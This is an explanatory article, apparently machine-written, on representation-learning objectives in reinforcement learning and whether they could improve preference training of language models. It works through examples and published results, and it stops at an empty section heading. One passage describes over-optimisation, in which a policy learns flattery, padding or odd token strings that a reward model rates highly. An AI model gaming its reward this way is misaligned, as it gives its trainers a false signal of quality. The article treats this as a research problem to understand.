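# Representation learning objectives in reinforcement learning and what they imply for training language models on preferences

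## What representation objectives are and where preference training could use them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. When the agent is a neural network, it must learn to turn its raw input, such as the pixels of a game screen, the joint angles of a robot or the words of a prompt, into a vector of internal features, called its representation. It must also learn to choose an action based on those features. Reward alone can train the network to do both, but reward is often scarce, so researchers sometimes add a second task, such as predicting what happens next, to improve the features. The network's error on this task is measured by a number called a loss, which training reduces. The loss for the second task is called an auxiliary objective.

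Suppose a laboratory has about ten demonstrations of a simulated robot running well and a much longer recording of the same robot running badly. A network that learns by copying the demonstrator can use only the ten good demonstrations. The long recording has little worth copying, but it repeatedly shows how the body moves when a motor pushes on a joint. In *Representation Matters*, Yang and Nachum (2021) asked whether features learned from such a recording could help a network learn more from the few good demonstrations. They also asked whether the features could help a network learn from the rewards stored in the recording itself, or by trial and error in a simulator that hides part of the sensor readings.

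Developers of language models face a similar imbalance, with vast amounts of text but comparatively few human judgements about which of two responses is better. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) asked whether representation objectives from reinforcement learning also help in this setting. Answering that question requires some terms from both fields.

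### States, actions and values

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The transition is how the room then warms or cools, which follows physics that the thermostat does not control. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that picks the action given the state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". In general, a policy π(a | s) gives a probability to each action a in state s.

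An agent should care about later rewards as well as the present one. The return from time t is therefore a sum over the future,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows the policy from then on.

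Suppose the room warms two degrees per step with the heater on and cools two degrees per step with it off, and γ = 0.9. From 68 degrees, the policy above keeps the room between 68 and 70 and earns 1 at every step, so V(68) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From 66 degrees, the same rewards start one step later, so V(66) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the thermostat leaves the heater off once at 66, the room falls to 64 and the rewards start three steps later than they do from 68, so Q(66, off) = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the policy does on average, so the advantage of leaving the heater off at 66 is 7.29 − 9 = −1.71. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate V or Q, and use its estimates to decide which actions the policy should take more often.

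A game agent sees thousands of pixels, most of which are irrelevant to what it should do. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) describe the usual solution as an encoder, a network that maps observations to a shorter vector that a policy or critic takes as input. They explain that the agent can't learn the best policy if the vector holds too little information, but that too much slows learning.

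Reinforcement learning methods also differ in where their data come from. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns from fresh experience collected with its latest policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from the off-policy case, in which the agent also reuses experience from its earlier policies while collecting more, and from the offline case, in which it learns from a fixed dataset and does not interact with the environment during training. In fields such as medicine or driving, using a fixed dataset is cheaper and safer than collecting new experience. The difficulty is distributional shift. A policy that departs from the recorded behaviour reaches states and tries actions that the dataset doesn't cover. The network's estimates there may be badly wrong, and the agent can't collect new data to correct them.

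### Pretraining an encoder and training it jointly

An auxiliary objective can be used before the main training or during it. In their standard procedure, Yang and Nachum used one beforehand to train an encoder for 200,000 steps on short stretches of recorded experience, then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its features for a million steps. Fine-tuning instead lets the main training keep adjusting the encoder. Freezing prevents a small or noisy set of labels from distorting the features, but it also leaves the policy without any features that pretraining missed, which fine-tuning can learn.

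In joint training the network minimises both losses at once:

L = L_main + λ·L_aux

Both losses train the same encoder, and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. At λ = 0 the auxiliary task has no influence; if λ is very large, the encoder learns features for the auxiliary task at the expense of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early and influential example, an agent called UNREAL for Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. In one kind of maze, the agent earns 1 point for an apple, 10 for reaching the goal, and nothing on most steps, so the main loss gives the encoder little information about what a rewarding situation looks like. UNREAL therefore adds several terms to the loss, each with its own weight, including one that trains the network to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward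 will be positive, negative or zero.

That term shows why a separate loss can be convenient. Jaderberg and colleagues drew its training examples so that half of them ended in a reward, a far higher share than the agent encountered. Sampling the same way for the main loss would have distorted the agent's estimate of how often rewards occur. The reward predictor's output isn't used to choose actions, so the skewed sample could change the features without directly biasing the policy or the value estimates.

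Echchahed and Castro also distinguish coupled encoders, which learn partly from the reward loss, from decoupled encoders, which learn only from the auxiliary objective. A decoupled encoder can still train at the same time as the policy. Experiments with decoupled encoders test whether the auxiliary objective is enough by itself, while experiments with coupled encoders test whether it helps when added to the reward loss.

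### How preferences train a language model

Preference training starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers first tune it on example questions with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text. Then they collect preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The dataset can be fairly small. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

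The next step turns these labels into a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden strength r(x, y) and that only the difference in strength matters. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r is

P = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss is −log P. If a network scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, then P = σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so the absolute level of a score means nothing.

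The reward model, the network that produces the scores, is usually a language model (the backbone) with a small output layer (the reward head). The head takes the hidden state at the last token of the response and outputs one number. A hidden state is the vector that the network computes at a given token, and it is the representation in this setting. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, a linear head has about 4,096 weights, while the backbone has billions, so nearly everything the score can depend on must already be in the hidden state. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the backbone as well as the head, but it provides little information for this, because a label saying which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, however long the responses are. Developers also tend to make only one pass over the preference data, to avoid overfitting.

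Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which is the language model itself, to write responses that score well. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and β sets the price of moving. Two algorithms dominate the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, estimates the advantage of each token with a critic, and raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage. It limits each update by clipping: if the new policy already makes a good token more than, say, 1.2 times as likely as the policy that wrote it did, that token brings no further push. The critic is usually another copy of the language model and takes up a good deal of memory.

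Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a learned value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. To get a response's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean from the response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the best response has an advantage of about +1.41, the worst about −1.41 and the middle two 0. Every token of a response receives the same advantage.

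Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model too. For any reward function, the policy that solves the objective above is π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, so that term cancels, and developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. If β = 0.1 and the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 relative to the reference and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, the implicit score difference is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1 and the loss is again 0.31.

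All these routes optimise a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. At first, responses improve as the score rises. If training continues, the score may keep rising while true quality levels off and then falls, as the policy learns to produce long-winded text, flattery or odd strings of tokens that the reward model rates highly. This is called over-optimisation. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, an over-optimised policy does get better at the task it was set, but that task is the wrong one. Lambert illustrates this with an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's.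 The KL penalty slows over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

### Where the two settings match

Preference training is similar enough to control tasks to suggest experiments, but the two differ in ways that make the outcome not obvious. Lambert describes two ways to define an action for a language model, either as the whole response or as a single token.

| | Games and simulated robots | Preference training of language models |
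|---|---|---|
| State | Screen image or sensor readings | The prompt, or the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A button press or motor command | The whole response, or the next token |
| Transition | Game rules or physics, unknown to the agent at the start | None after a whole response; after a token, the text grows by that token |
| Reward | A signal from the environment, often step by step | Usually one score from a reward model for the finished response |
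| Discount factor | Below 1 | Usually 1 |
| Offline data | Recorded states, actions and often rewards | Preference pairs, together with the pretraining text |
| Starting network | Usually random weights | A pretrained language model |

The transition objective in the table needs a different target when it is applied to text. A network that predicts the next frame of a game has to learn something about how the game works. In text, once the model has chosen a token, the next state is just the old text plus that token, so predicting it teaches the model nothing. The target could instead be a later part of the response or a reply from outside the model. Language models that use tools receive such replies, including search results and error messages, but Lambert notes that standard practice is to leave those tokens out of the loss so that the model does not learn to predict them.

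An auxiliary objective could enter preference training at three points. It could shape the reward model's hidden states while that model learns from preference pairs, and any benefit would then reach the policy only through more accurate scores. It could be added to the policy's own loss under PPO, GRPO or DPO. InstructGPT's training did something similar by mixing next-token prediction on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning stage, though the purpose was to preserve old abilities rather than learn better features. Under PPO, it could also help train the critic, which predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response, much as a critic does in a game. GRPO and DPO have no critic.

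### Three views

On one view, representation objectives improve policies because reward provides too little training signal for a large network to learn good features, while predicting or comparing states provides much more. Preference labels also provide little signal, so language models should benefit from these objectives too.

Others accept that agents with auxiliary objectives have often scored better, but attribute the gains to other changes that came with the objective, such as altered input images, a different network design, steadier optimisation or more careful tuning. If they are right, developers could get these gains without the extra loss, and results from games and robotics give little reason to expect the loss itself to help a language model.

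The remaining view is that good representations matter but language models already have them, because predicting the next token across a huge body of text is itself a representation objective on offline data. If so, label quality or the policy's exploitation of the reward model limits preference training, and an additional loss on the hidden states would address neither.

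## What each kind of auxiliary objective makes a network learn

If an auxiliary loss improves a policy through better features, the encoder must have kept information that the policy needs and would otherwise have lacked. The encoder keeps different parts of the input depending on what the network has to predict.

As an example, an agent moves a bead around an upright hoop with six stops, numbered 0 to 5 clockwise from the top. At each step, it moves the bead one stop in either direction. The reward is the bead's height: 1 at the top, 0.5 at stops 1 and 5, −0.5 at stops 2 and 4, and −1 at the bottom. The agent sees a picture with three separate parts: the hoop with its bead, a lamp that is on or off at random at each step, and a patterned wall. The wall stays the same throughout an episode (one run from start to finish) but differs between episodes. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues,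 2026) divides robot videos similarly, into content that the agent controls, unpredictable distractors, and a background that is constant within an episode.

The table shows what the features must contain for each loss to reach its minimum.

| The network predicts | Bead's position | Lamp | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present picture (reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reward after an action | Yes, if the reward is height | No | No |
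| The action between two pictures (inverse model) | Only in part | No | No |
| The next picture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its own next features (self-prediction) | Not required | No | Not required |
| Which picture comes next, among pictures from other episodes | Not if all walls differ | No | Yes |
| Which picture comes next, among pictures from the same episode | Yes | No | No |
| Random signals from the future | Yes | No | No |

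In the formulas below, o_t is the picture at time t, a_t is the action, and z_t = φ(o_t) is the vector of features that the encoder φ computes.

### Reconstruction and reward prediction

A reconstruction loss trains a second network, the decoder d, to redraw the picture from the features:

L = ‖d(z_t) − o_t‖²

To copy the image perfectly, the encoder must store the bead's position, the lamp and the wall. If the feature vector is too small for all three, the loss falls most when the encoder stores whatever accounts for the most pixel variation. If the wall fills 90 pixels out of 100 and the bead fills one, leaving out the bead barely raises the loss. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) describes a similar effect in photographs, where a network trained to copy images learned the high-variance patterns first and the features most useful for recognising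 objects last.

Reconstruction doesn't always lose small objects, though. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained encoders on short videos of a single dot that moved according to known actions. They added background noise that either changed at every frame or stayed fixed for the whole video. They froze the encoder and trained a linear layer, called a probe, to read the dot's position from the features. Reconstruction did well with both kinds of noise, even when the noise was one and a half times as bright as the dot, but it needed more tuning than the other methods when the changing noise was bright.

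Reward prediction minimises (r̂(z_t, a_t) − r)², where r is the reward that follows the action and r̂ is the network's prediction. From stop 1, moving anticlockwise leads to a height of 1 and moving clockwise leads to −0.5. From stop 5, the outcomes are reversed. No two stops share the same pair of outcomes, so the features must identify the stop, but the encoder can discard information about the lamp and the wall.

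This depends on the reward being informative. If the reward were 1 at the top and 0 at every other stop, neither move from stops 0, 2, 3 or 4 would earn a reward, so the loss would no longer train the network to distinguish those four stops. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues, 2023) warns that when rewards are sparse or constant, an encoder trained on reward prediction alone may produce features almost unrelated to the observation.

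### Inverse models and forward prediction

An inverse model predicts the action from the features before and after it, with the loss −log p(a_t | z_t, z_{t+1}). The encoder can drop the lamp and the wall because neither shows which way the bead moved. In the experiment by Sobal and colleagues, the inverse model located the moving dot under every kind of noise tested.

However, an inverse model needs only enough information to tell the two moves apart. On the hoop, a code that repeats every three stops is enough, because clockwise moves always step the code forwards and anticlockwise moves always step it back. Stops 1 and 4 then have the same code, but the shortest way to the top is anticlockwise from stop 1 and clockwise from stop 4, so a policy given only this code cannot act well at both.

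In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used a counterexample of this type to prove that inverse objectives can merge states that a policy must distinguish. Training the features to predict the current reward as well doesn't always solve the problem. If only the top gave a reward, stops 1 and 4 would both have a reward of 0 and could still share a code.

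An inverse model can also miss anything the agent doesn't move, such as a traffic light. Sobal and colleagues tested this with three dots, only one of which the agent controlled. According to Zhang and colleagues, who reinterpreted the results, the probe's error was 0.035 for the controlled dot and 0.272 for a stationary one, where chance is 0.235.

Forward prediction of the raw observation uses a transition network g, which takes the features and the action, followed by a decoder:

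L = ‖d(g(z_t, a_t)) − o_{t+1}‖²

The encoder keeps the current position, because it and the action determine the next position, and it keeps the wall, because the wall will still be there. It can drop the lamp, because the lamp's current state does not affect its next one. The decoder still has to draw the lamp. If on is 1 and off is 0, its best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 that training cannot remove.

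A variant predicts the change o_{t+1} − o_t. The wall cancels out, but the lamp's expected change is +0.5 if it is off and −0.5 if it is on, so the features must encode whether the lamp is on.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested how having to predict noise affects performance by adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to the sensor readings of simulated robots. As the noise grew, agents that predicted the next observation lost performance much faster than agents that predicted their own next features. But across 20 small grid puzzles with clean observations and a reward only at the end, predicting the next observation worked better.

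### Self-prediction and collapse

Self-prediction does without the decoder and compares features with features:

L = ‖g(z_t, a_t) − sg(φ̄(o_{t+1}))‖²

The target encoder φ̄ is either φ itself or a slowly updated copy of it. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the target fixed, so training adjusts only the prediction. Training does not push the encoder to include the lamp, because g could not predict it and including it would raise the error.

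Because the network produces its own targets, it can reach zero loss with features that contain no information about the pictures. This failure, called representation collapse, happens for example when φ outputs the number 7 for every picture and g always outputs 7.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why training can avoid collapse. It analyses a simple case in which the encoder is a table Φ with a row for each state and a column for each feature, and the predictor is a matrix that learns fast enough to be optimal at every moment. As in any least-squares fit, the predictor's errors are then uncorrelated with the features it takes as input. With a stop-gradient, the update to Φ depends only on those errors, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant. This matrix determines the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, so training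 can rotate the columns but can't shrink them to zero or merge them. In simulations, the columns began to align when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

The proof covers only linear models, but Ni and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks on simulated robots. Without a stop-gradient, the number of independent features fell sharply from its initial 50, and so did the returns.

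Features that contain only the wall also give zero loss, because g can just copy them forward, so ruling out constant features isn't enough. Many methods penalize features that vary too little across a batch of examples, but the wall varies across a batch because different episodes have different walls. Sobal and colleagues found that latent prediction with such a penalty located the dot when the noise changed at every frame but failed when the noise was fixed. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports a test in which fixed noise also stopped a recent pixel-based model from learning how a simulated robot scene moves.

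Zhang and colleagues proved that if the backgrounds are varied enough, no penalty on the overall distribution of single feature vectors can rule out this solution. They then trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the scene changes with every episode. With a distribution penalty but no inverse model, the features stayed varied, but plans based on them were hardly better than doing nothing. Adding an inverse-model loss made planning work. This makes sense because the wall alone can't reveal the action. Another way to tie the features to the environment is to also predict the next observation, as the agent in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) does.

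### Contrastive prediction

A contrastive loss has the network pick out the true next state from a set of alternatives. If ẑ is the prediction, z⁺ the features of the true next picture, z⁻ the features of a wrong one (a negative) and s a similarity score, the common InfoNCE loss is

L = −log [ exp s(ẑ, z⁺) / (exp s(ẑ, z⁺) + Σ exp s(ẑ, z⁻)) ]

A constant encoder can't minimise this loss, because it gives every candidate the same score. With one true picture and 15 negatives, a constant encoder's loss is log 16 ≈ 2.77.

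The source of the negatives determines what the encoder learns. Suppose they come from 15 other episodes, each with its own wall. Features that contain only the wall single out the true picture, so the loss can approach 0. With features that contain only the bead's position, the average loss can't fall below about 1.16, because on average two or three of the negatives show the bead at the same stop. Once the features include the wall, adding the position doesn't reduce the loss further. If the negatives come from the same episode, every candidate has the same wall, so the encoder must use the position.

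Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, compared the two choices on the moving dot and on videos of a real pendulum. When negatives came from other recordings, the probe's error rose towards chance as the fixed noise grew stronger. When they came from the same recording, the error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the true positions. Using negatives from the same recording requires each recording to cover a wide range of states. It also makes the network discard the background even when it matters, for example if the wall's pattern showed which stop gave the reward.

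Some contrastive methods leave the action out of the prediction. Rakelly and colleagues showed that the features may then merge states that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, even if the agent needs a different action in each. In their four-state example, the best policy on the merged features earned half the achievable return.

### Early tests and random targets

Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) made an early comparison of several of these losses in *Loss is its own Reward*. They pretrained encoders on frames from random play in six Atari games, then trained the agents on reward as usual. One task, an early form of contrastive prediction, was to spot a frame swapped in from another moment. Training on reward prediction, frame-spotting and an inverse model together gave final scores between 99% and 111% of the baseline's. The area under the learning curve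 rose about 1.3-fold over the whole of training and 2.7-fold over the first sixth, so the agents mostly learned faster and did not end up much better. One form of reconstruction cut the final score to 51% of the baseline's in one game and 62% in another. No single task was best across the games, and small differences are unreliable because each condition had only three runs.

If no target is clearly best, the choice may matter less than having many of them. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) generated targets at random. They cut the game screen into 16 patches, reduced each patch to one number with a random linear function, and recorded how much that number changed at each step. The network then had to predict sums of these changes over future steps if the agent took particular actions.

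When the bead moves along the hoop, a random sum of the hoop's pixels changes by an amount that depends on where the bead started, so the network needs to represent the bead's position. The features don't need to represent the wall, which never changes, or the lamp, which has a 50% chance of switching regardless of whether it is on or off.

Zheng and colleagues then trained agents with decoupled encoders, which learned only from the random predictions. Across 49 Atari games, these agents still outscored a standard actor-critic agent whose encoder learned from reward. The structure of the predictions affected performance. In tests on six games, agents did worst in every game when the predictions looked only one step ahead, and removing the actions from the predictions also lowered performance.

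### Why predictive features make values easier to learn

Features that predict both the next reward and the next features make the critic's task much simpler. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = wᵀz, and that under the current policy the expected next features are Wz for some matrix W. The expected features after t steps are then Wᵗz, and the value is

V(z) = wᵀz + γ·wᵀWz + γ²·wᵀW²z + … = wᵀ(I − γW)⁻¹z

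The sum converges as long as repeated multiplication by γW shrinks every vector toward zero. The value is then also a weighted sum of the features, with weights (I − γWᵀ)⁻¹w, so the critic needs to learn only one number per feature.

We can check this on the hoop. Suppose the bead's height is the only feature, so w = 1, and the policy chooses its direction at random. From the top, both moves lead to 0.5. From 0.5, they lead to 1 or −0.5, which average 0.25. The expected next height is always half the current one, so W = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the weight is 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82, which matches the sum of the discounted rewards starting from the top, 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 + … ≈ 1.82.

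Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this result, which goes back to earlier work on linear methods, to motivate their agent MR.Q. They also bounded the damage when the two predictions are imperfect. The error in the value is at most

(reward error + largest value weight × total feature error) / (1 − γ)

If both errors on the hoop were 0.05, the bound would be (0.05 + 1.82 × 0.05) × 10 ≈ 1.4, while the true value at the top is 1.82. Small prediction errors therefore guarantee little when γ is close to 1, although actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

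The matrix W is also specific to one policy. Height is enough to evaluate random moves, but choosing moves that raise the bead requires knowing which side of the hoop it is on. Fujimoto and colleagues deal with this by predicting the next state's features without the next action and by letting the critic be non-linear, though the exact linear result then no longer holds.

Self-prediction doesn't include the reward, but features trained with both self-prediction and a critic can still determine the expected reward. Ni and colleagues proved that this holds if the features determine both the optimal Q-function and the distribution of the next features. The expected reward is then Q(z, a) minus γ times the expected best Q-value at the next step.

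### What good features do not guarantee

An objective can preserve everything a policy needs and still fill the features with irrelevant detail. Rakelly and colleagues proved that features which capture as much as possible about the next state, given the action, are sufficient for any reward function. They are sufficient because they retain everything predictable, including details irrelevant to a given task. If the feature vector is small, these details may take up space needed for relevant information. This may partly explain why results vary so much between tasks. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

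There is also a limit that better features can't remove. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) considers a game in which the agent turns left or right at each level of a branching tree, and only one final state gives a reward of 1. A tree with 20 levels of states has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, final states. The paper gives each state a feature vector nearly at right angles to all the others, which is possible with far fewer dimensions than states. At each level, only the state on the path to the reward has an optimal value of 1. Using that state's feature vector as the weights gives a score near 1 for that state and near 0 for the rest, so a linear critic can represent the values with a small error everywhere.

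The agent, however, doesn't know which weights to use. When it visits one final state and finds no reward, it learns almost nothing about the others, so it has to try a large share of them. In general, with H levels, d features and an error of δ in the linear fit, where δ is at least on the order of √(H/d), the number of attempts needed grows at least in proportion to the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2^H, and exp(dδ²/16). This holds even if the agent knows in advance where every action leads.

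This is a worst case, since a reward like the bead's height gives guidance at every step. The result also depends on the small error. Earlier work shows that in games without randomness, if the features express the optimal Q-function exactly, a number of attempts polynomial in the size of the problem is enough. Du and colleagues prove that if the features express only the optimal policy exactly, the number of attempts can still grow exponentially. If the agent can watch an expert follow that policy, it can learn to copy the expert from only a polynomial number of examples.

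## The case that representation objectives improve policy learning

Supporters of representation objectives argue first that reward is a weak training signal. Reward is scarce in many tasks, and the critic's target changes during training. The critic learns to match the reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value, and that estimate changes as the critic and the policy improve. On the hoop with γ = 0.9, stop 1 has a value of about 0.91 if the agent moves at random and about 7.37 if it follows the best policy, which keeps the bead moving between the top and a neighbouring stop.

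The bead's position after a clockwise move from stop 1 doesn't depend on the policy. Predicting the bead's next position gives the encoder a detailed target at every step, and the target stays correct while the policy changes. Recordings supply such targets too, even if they contain no rewards and little behaviour worth copying.

Fujimoto and colleagues use this contrast to justify training features separately from the value function. They also apply it to model-based agents, which learn to predict their environment and use the predictions to plan or to generate practice data. They hypothesize that the real benefit of learning a model is the features the network acquires. If so, an agent that never plans could get the same benefit with much less computation.

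### Pretraining on recordings of simulated robots

Yang and Nachum tested pretraining on D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots. They chose recordings of four robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper, a walker and an ant) controlled by policies that ranged from mediocre to expert. They then used the pretrained features in three ways.

| Use | Recording for pretraining | What the policy learns from |
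|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Mediocre behaviour, plus the few demonstrations | The first 10,000 or 25,000 steps of an expert recording, about 10 or 25 runs |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Any of four skill levels | The same recording, using BRAC, an actor-critic algorithm that penalises departures from the recorded behaviour |
| Online reinforcement learning | Any of four skill levels, with a random sensor reading set to zero | Fresh experience with the same masking, using SAC, a standard online algorithm |

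Each use had 16 combinations of robot and data. With five random seeds per combination, each objective had 240 training runs across all uses. Every encoder had two hidden layers and 256 output features, and was frozen after training. The baseline policy took the raw sensor readings as input.

On average, the pretrained features raised scores 1.5-fold in imitation, 2.5-fold in offline reinforcement learning and by 15% in online reinforcement learning. The offline gain can't come from extra data, because the encoder and the policy learned from the same recording. The baseline was weak, though, because Yang and Nachum used one penalty and learning rate for all robots, while BRAC's developers had used different ones for different robots. The gain was also clearer on recordings that included expert behaviour than on those with only mediocre behaviour.

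Several objectives performed poorly, including predicting the next raw state, predicting the next features, and bisimulation, which places two states close together if they lead to similar rewards and similar futures. Yang and Nachum left both kinds of forward prediction out of the offline and online reinforcement learning comparison because they diverged and produced invalid numbers. For bisimulation, they averaged only the successful runs, which inflates its score.

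The divergence may have occurred because Yang and Nachum measured each prediction by its log-probability. If continuous features shrink towards a single point, the probability density there can grow without bound, and the loss falls towards minus infinity.

Later results suggest that forward prediction itself wasn't the problem. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares combinations of losses on three D4RL datasets recorded from experts. The combination with the highest average returns predicts the next state's features and adds a penalty that prevents collapse by pushing the feature vectors of different states towards right angles.

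In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a different fault in an agent that predicts the next raw observation. Some sensors have a much wider range of values than others, so their errors dominate the loss and the encoder learns little about the rest. The agent's prediction loss was 0.015 on the ant but 139 on a humanoid. It scored 8,156 on the ant, compared with 7,514 for MR.Q, but on a running dog, another complex body, it scored 66 to MR.Q's 300.

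### Which objectives won, and why

In Yang and Nachum's comparison, attentive contrastive learning (ACL) worked best for imitation. ACL takes eight consecutive states with their actions and rewards, hides some of them at random, and passes the rest through a transformer. For each hidden state, the network must pick out the true state's features from those of other states. Temporal contrastive learning and a value prediction network worked best for offline and online reinforcement learning. Temporal contrastive learning matches a state's features with those of later states. The value prediction network uses a state and a series of actions to predict the coming rewards and the value that follows them.

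All three objectives predict one part of a stretch of experience from another part. Yang and Nachum call this family contrastive self-prediction, although the value prediction network doesn't contrast states with one another. Stretches of eight states generally worked better than stretches of two. Yang and Nachum think this is because a recording may mix several policies, so earlier states help identify which policy was acting and predict what it will do next.

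Conditions here also favoured contrastive losses. Yang and Nachum drew the negatives from the whole recording, which would have been risky if each episode had its own background, like the wall in the hoop example, but a robot's sensor readings contain no such background.

They then changed ACL one factor at a time.

| Change | Imitation | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also predict or reconstruct actions and rewards | Worse | Better | Better |
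| Use discrete features (16 groups of 16 categories) | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Let policy training adjust the encoder | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Better for three robots, much worse for the ant |
| Train the objective alongside the policy, not beforehand | Much worse | Much worse | Much better |

Imitation is the use most like preference training, and the only one where reward prediction and joint training both lowered scores. However, an encoder that learned only to reconstruct the recorded action did well in imitation and poorly elsewhere.

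The paper's summary learning curves show the best variant for each use. For online learning, the variant even differs by task, with joint training shown for the ant and half-cheetah and fine-tuning for the hopper and walker. A developer who had to choose one variant in advance would do less well than these curves suggest. The average gains of 1.5-fold, 2.5-fold and 15% don't have this problem because they come from the comparison before the ablations.

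### Learning from human games of NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, and only about 1% of human players finish it. The player has 121 possible actions, and a game can last close to a million steps. In *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training*, Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues (2023) pretrained an encoder on 184 million transitions from about 16,000 games by the ten best players on a public server. The recordings contain only the screens, without actions or rewards, so the researchers could not use inverse models or reward prediction.

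Their contrastive loss starts from one screen and has the network pick out a later screen of the same game. The gap between the two is random, with short gaps more likely, and the negatives come from the same game or from others. At the optimum, the network's score for a pair of screens is the logarithm of

(probability of the later screen given the present one) / (probability of the later screen in general),

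up to a constant factor. This information is useful to a critic because a state's value is, up to the factor 1/(1 − γ), the average reward over the states that follow, with sooner states counting for more. The probabilities describe what expert humans do next, though, so they fit a beginner's policy only roughly.

Mazoure and colleagues trained another network on the recordings to estimate how far apart in time two screens are, following an earlier method called Explore Like Experts. The agent then earns a bonus when the current screen looks further along than the one it saw a fixed number of steps earlier.

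The researchers tested both ideas on seven tasks, with five seeds each. Two tasks give frequent rewards, for raising the game score or for revealing the map. The other five give a single reward at the end, such as for reaching a certain depth or finding a character called the Oracle. Agents had 200 million steps per task, except for the Oracle task, where they had 500 million.

On the two tasks with frequent rewards, the pretrained encoder made learning much faster and raised final scores, while the progress bonus alone did worse than the plain agent. On the other five tasks, the encoder did poorly without the bonus, but the agent learned faster with both than with the bonus alone. Mazoure and colleagues report these gains as learning curves, not as a single speed-up factor. The results match the limit Du and colleagues proved, which is that good features help an agent learn from rewards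 it has found but don't guide its search for them.

Both agents with the bonus had access to the same human games, so the advantage of the pretrained encoder can't be due to expert data that the other agent lacked. In another test, the researchers replaced the contrastive encoder with the one from the progress network. The agent started improving sooner but ended up worse than an agent with the bonus and no pretrained encoder. This suggests that the choice of objective matters, and that pretraining on good data can even do harm. The two encoders aren't perfectly comparable, though, since the progress network took two screens as input at once.

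In their main experiments, Mazoure and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training a memory network and the output layers above it. Training the encoder as well made no significant difference on most tasks.

### Features learned only from prediction

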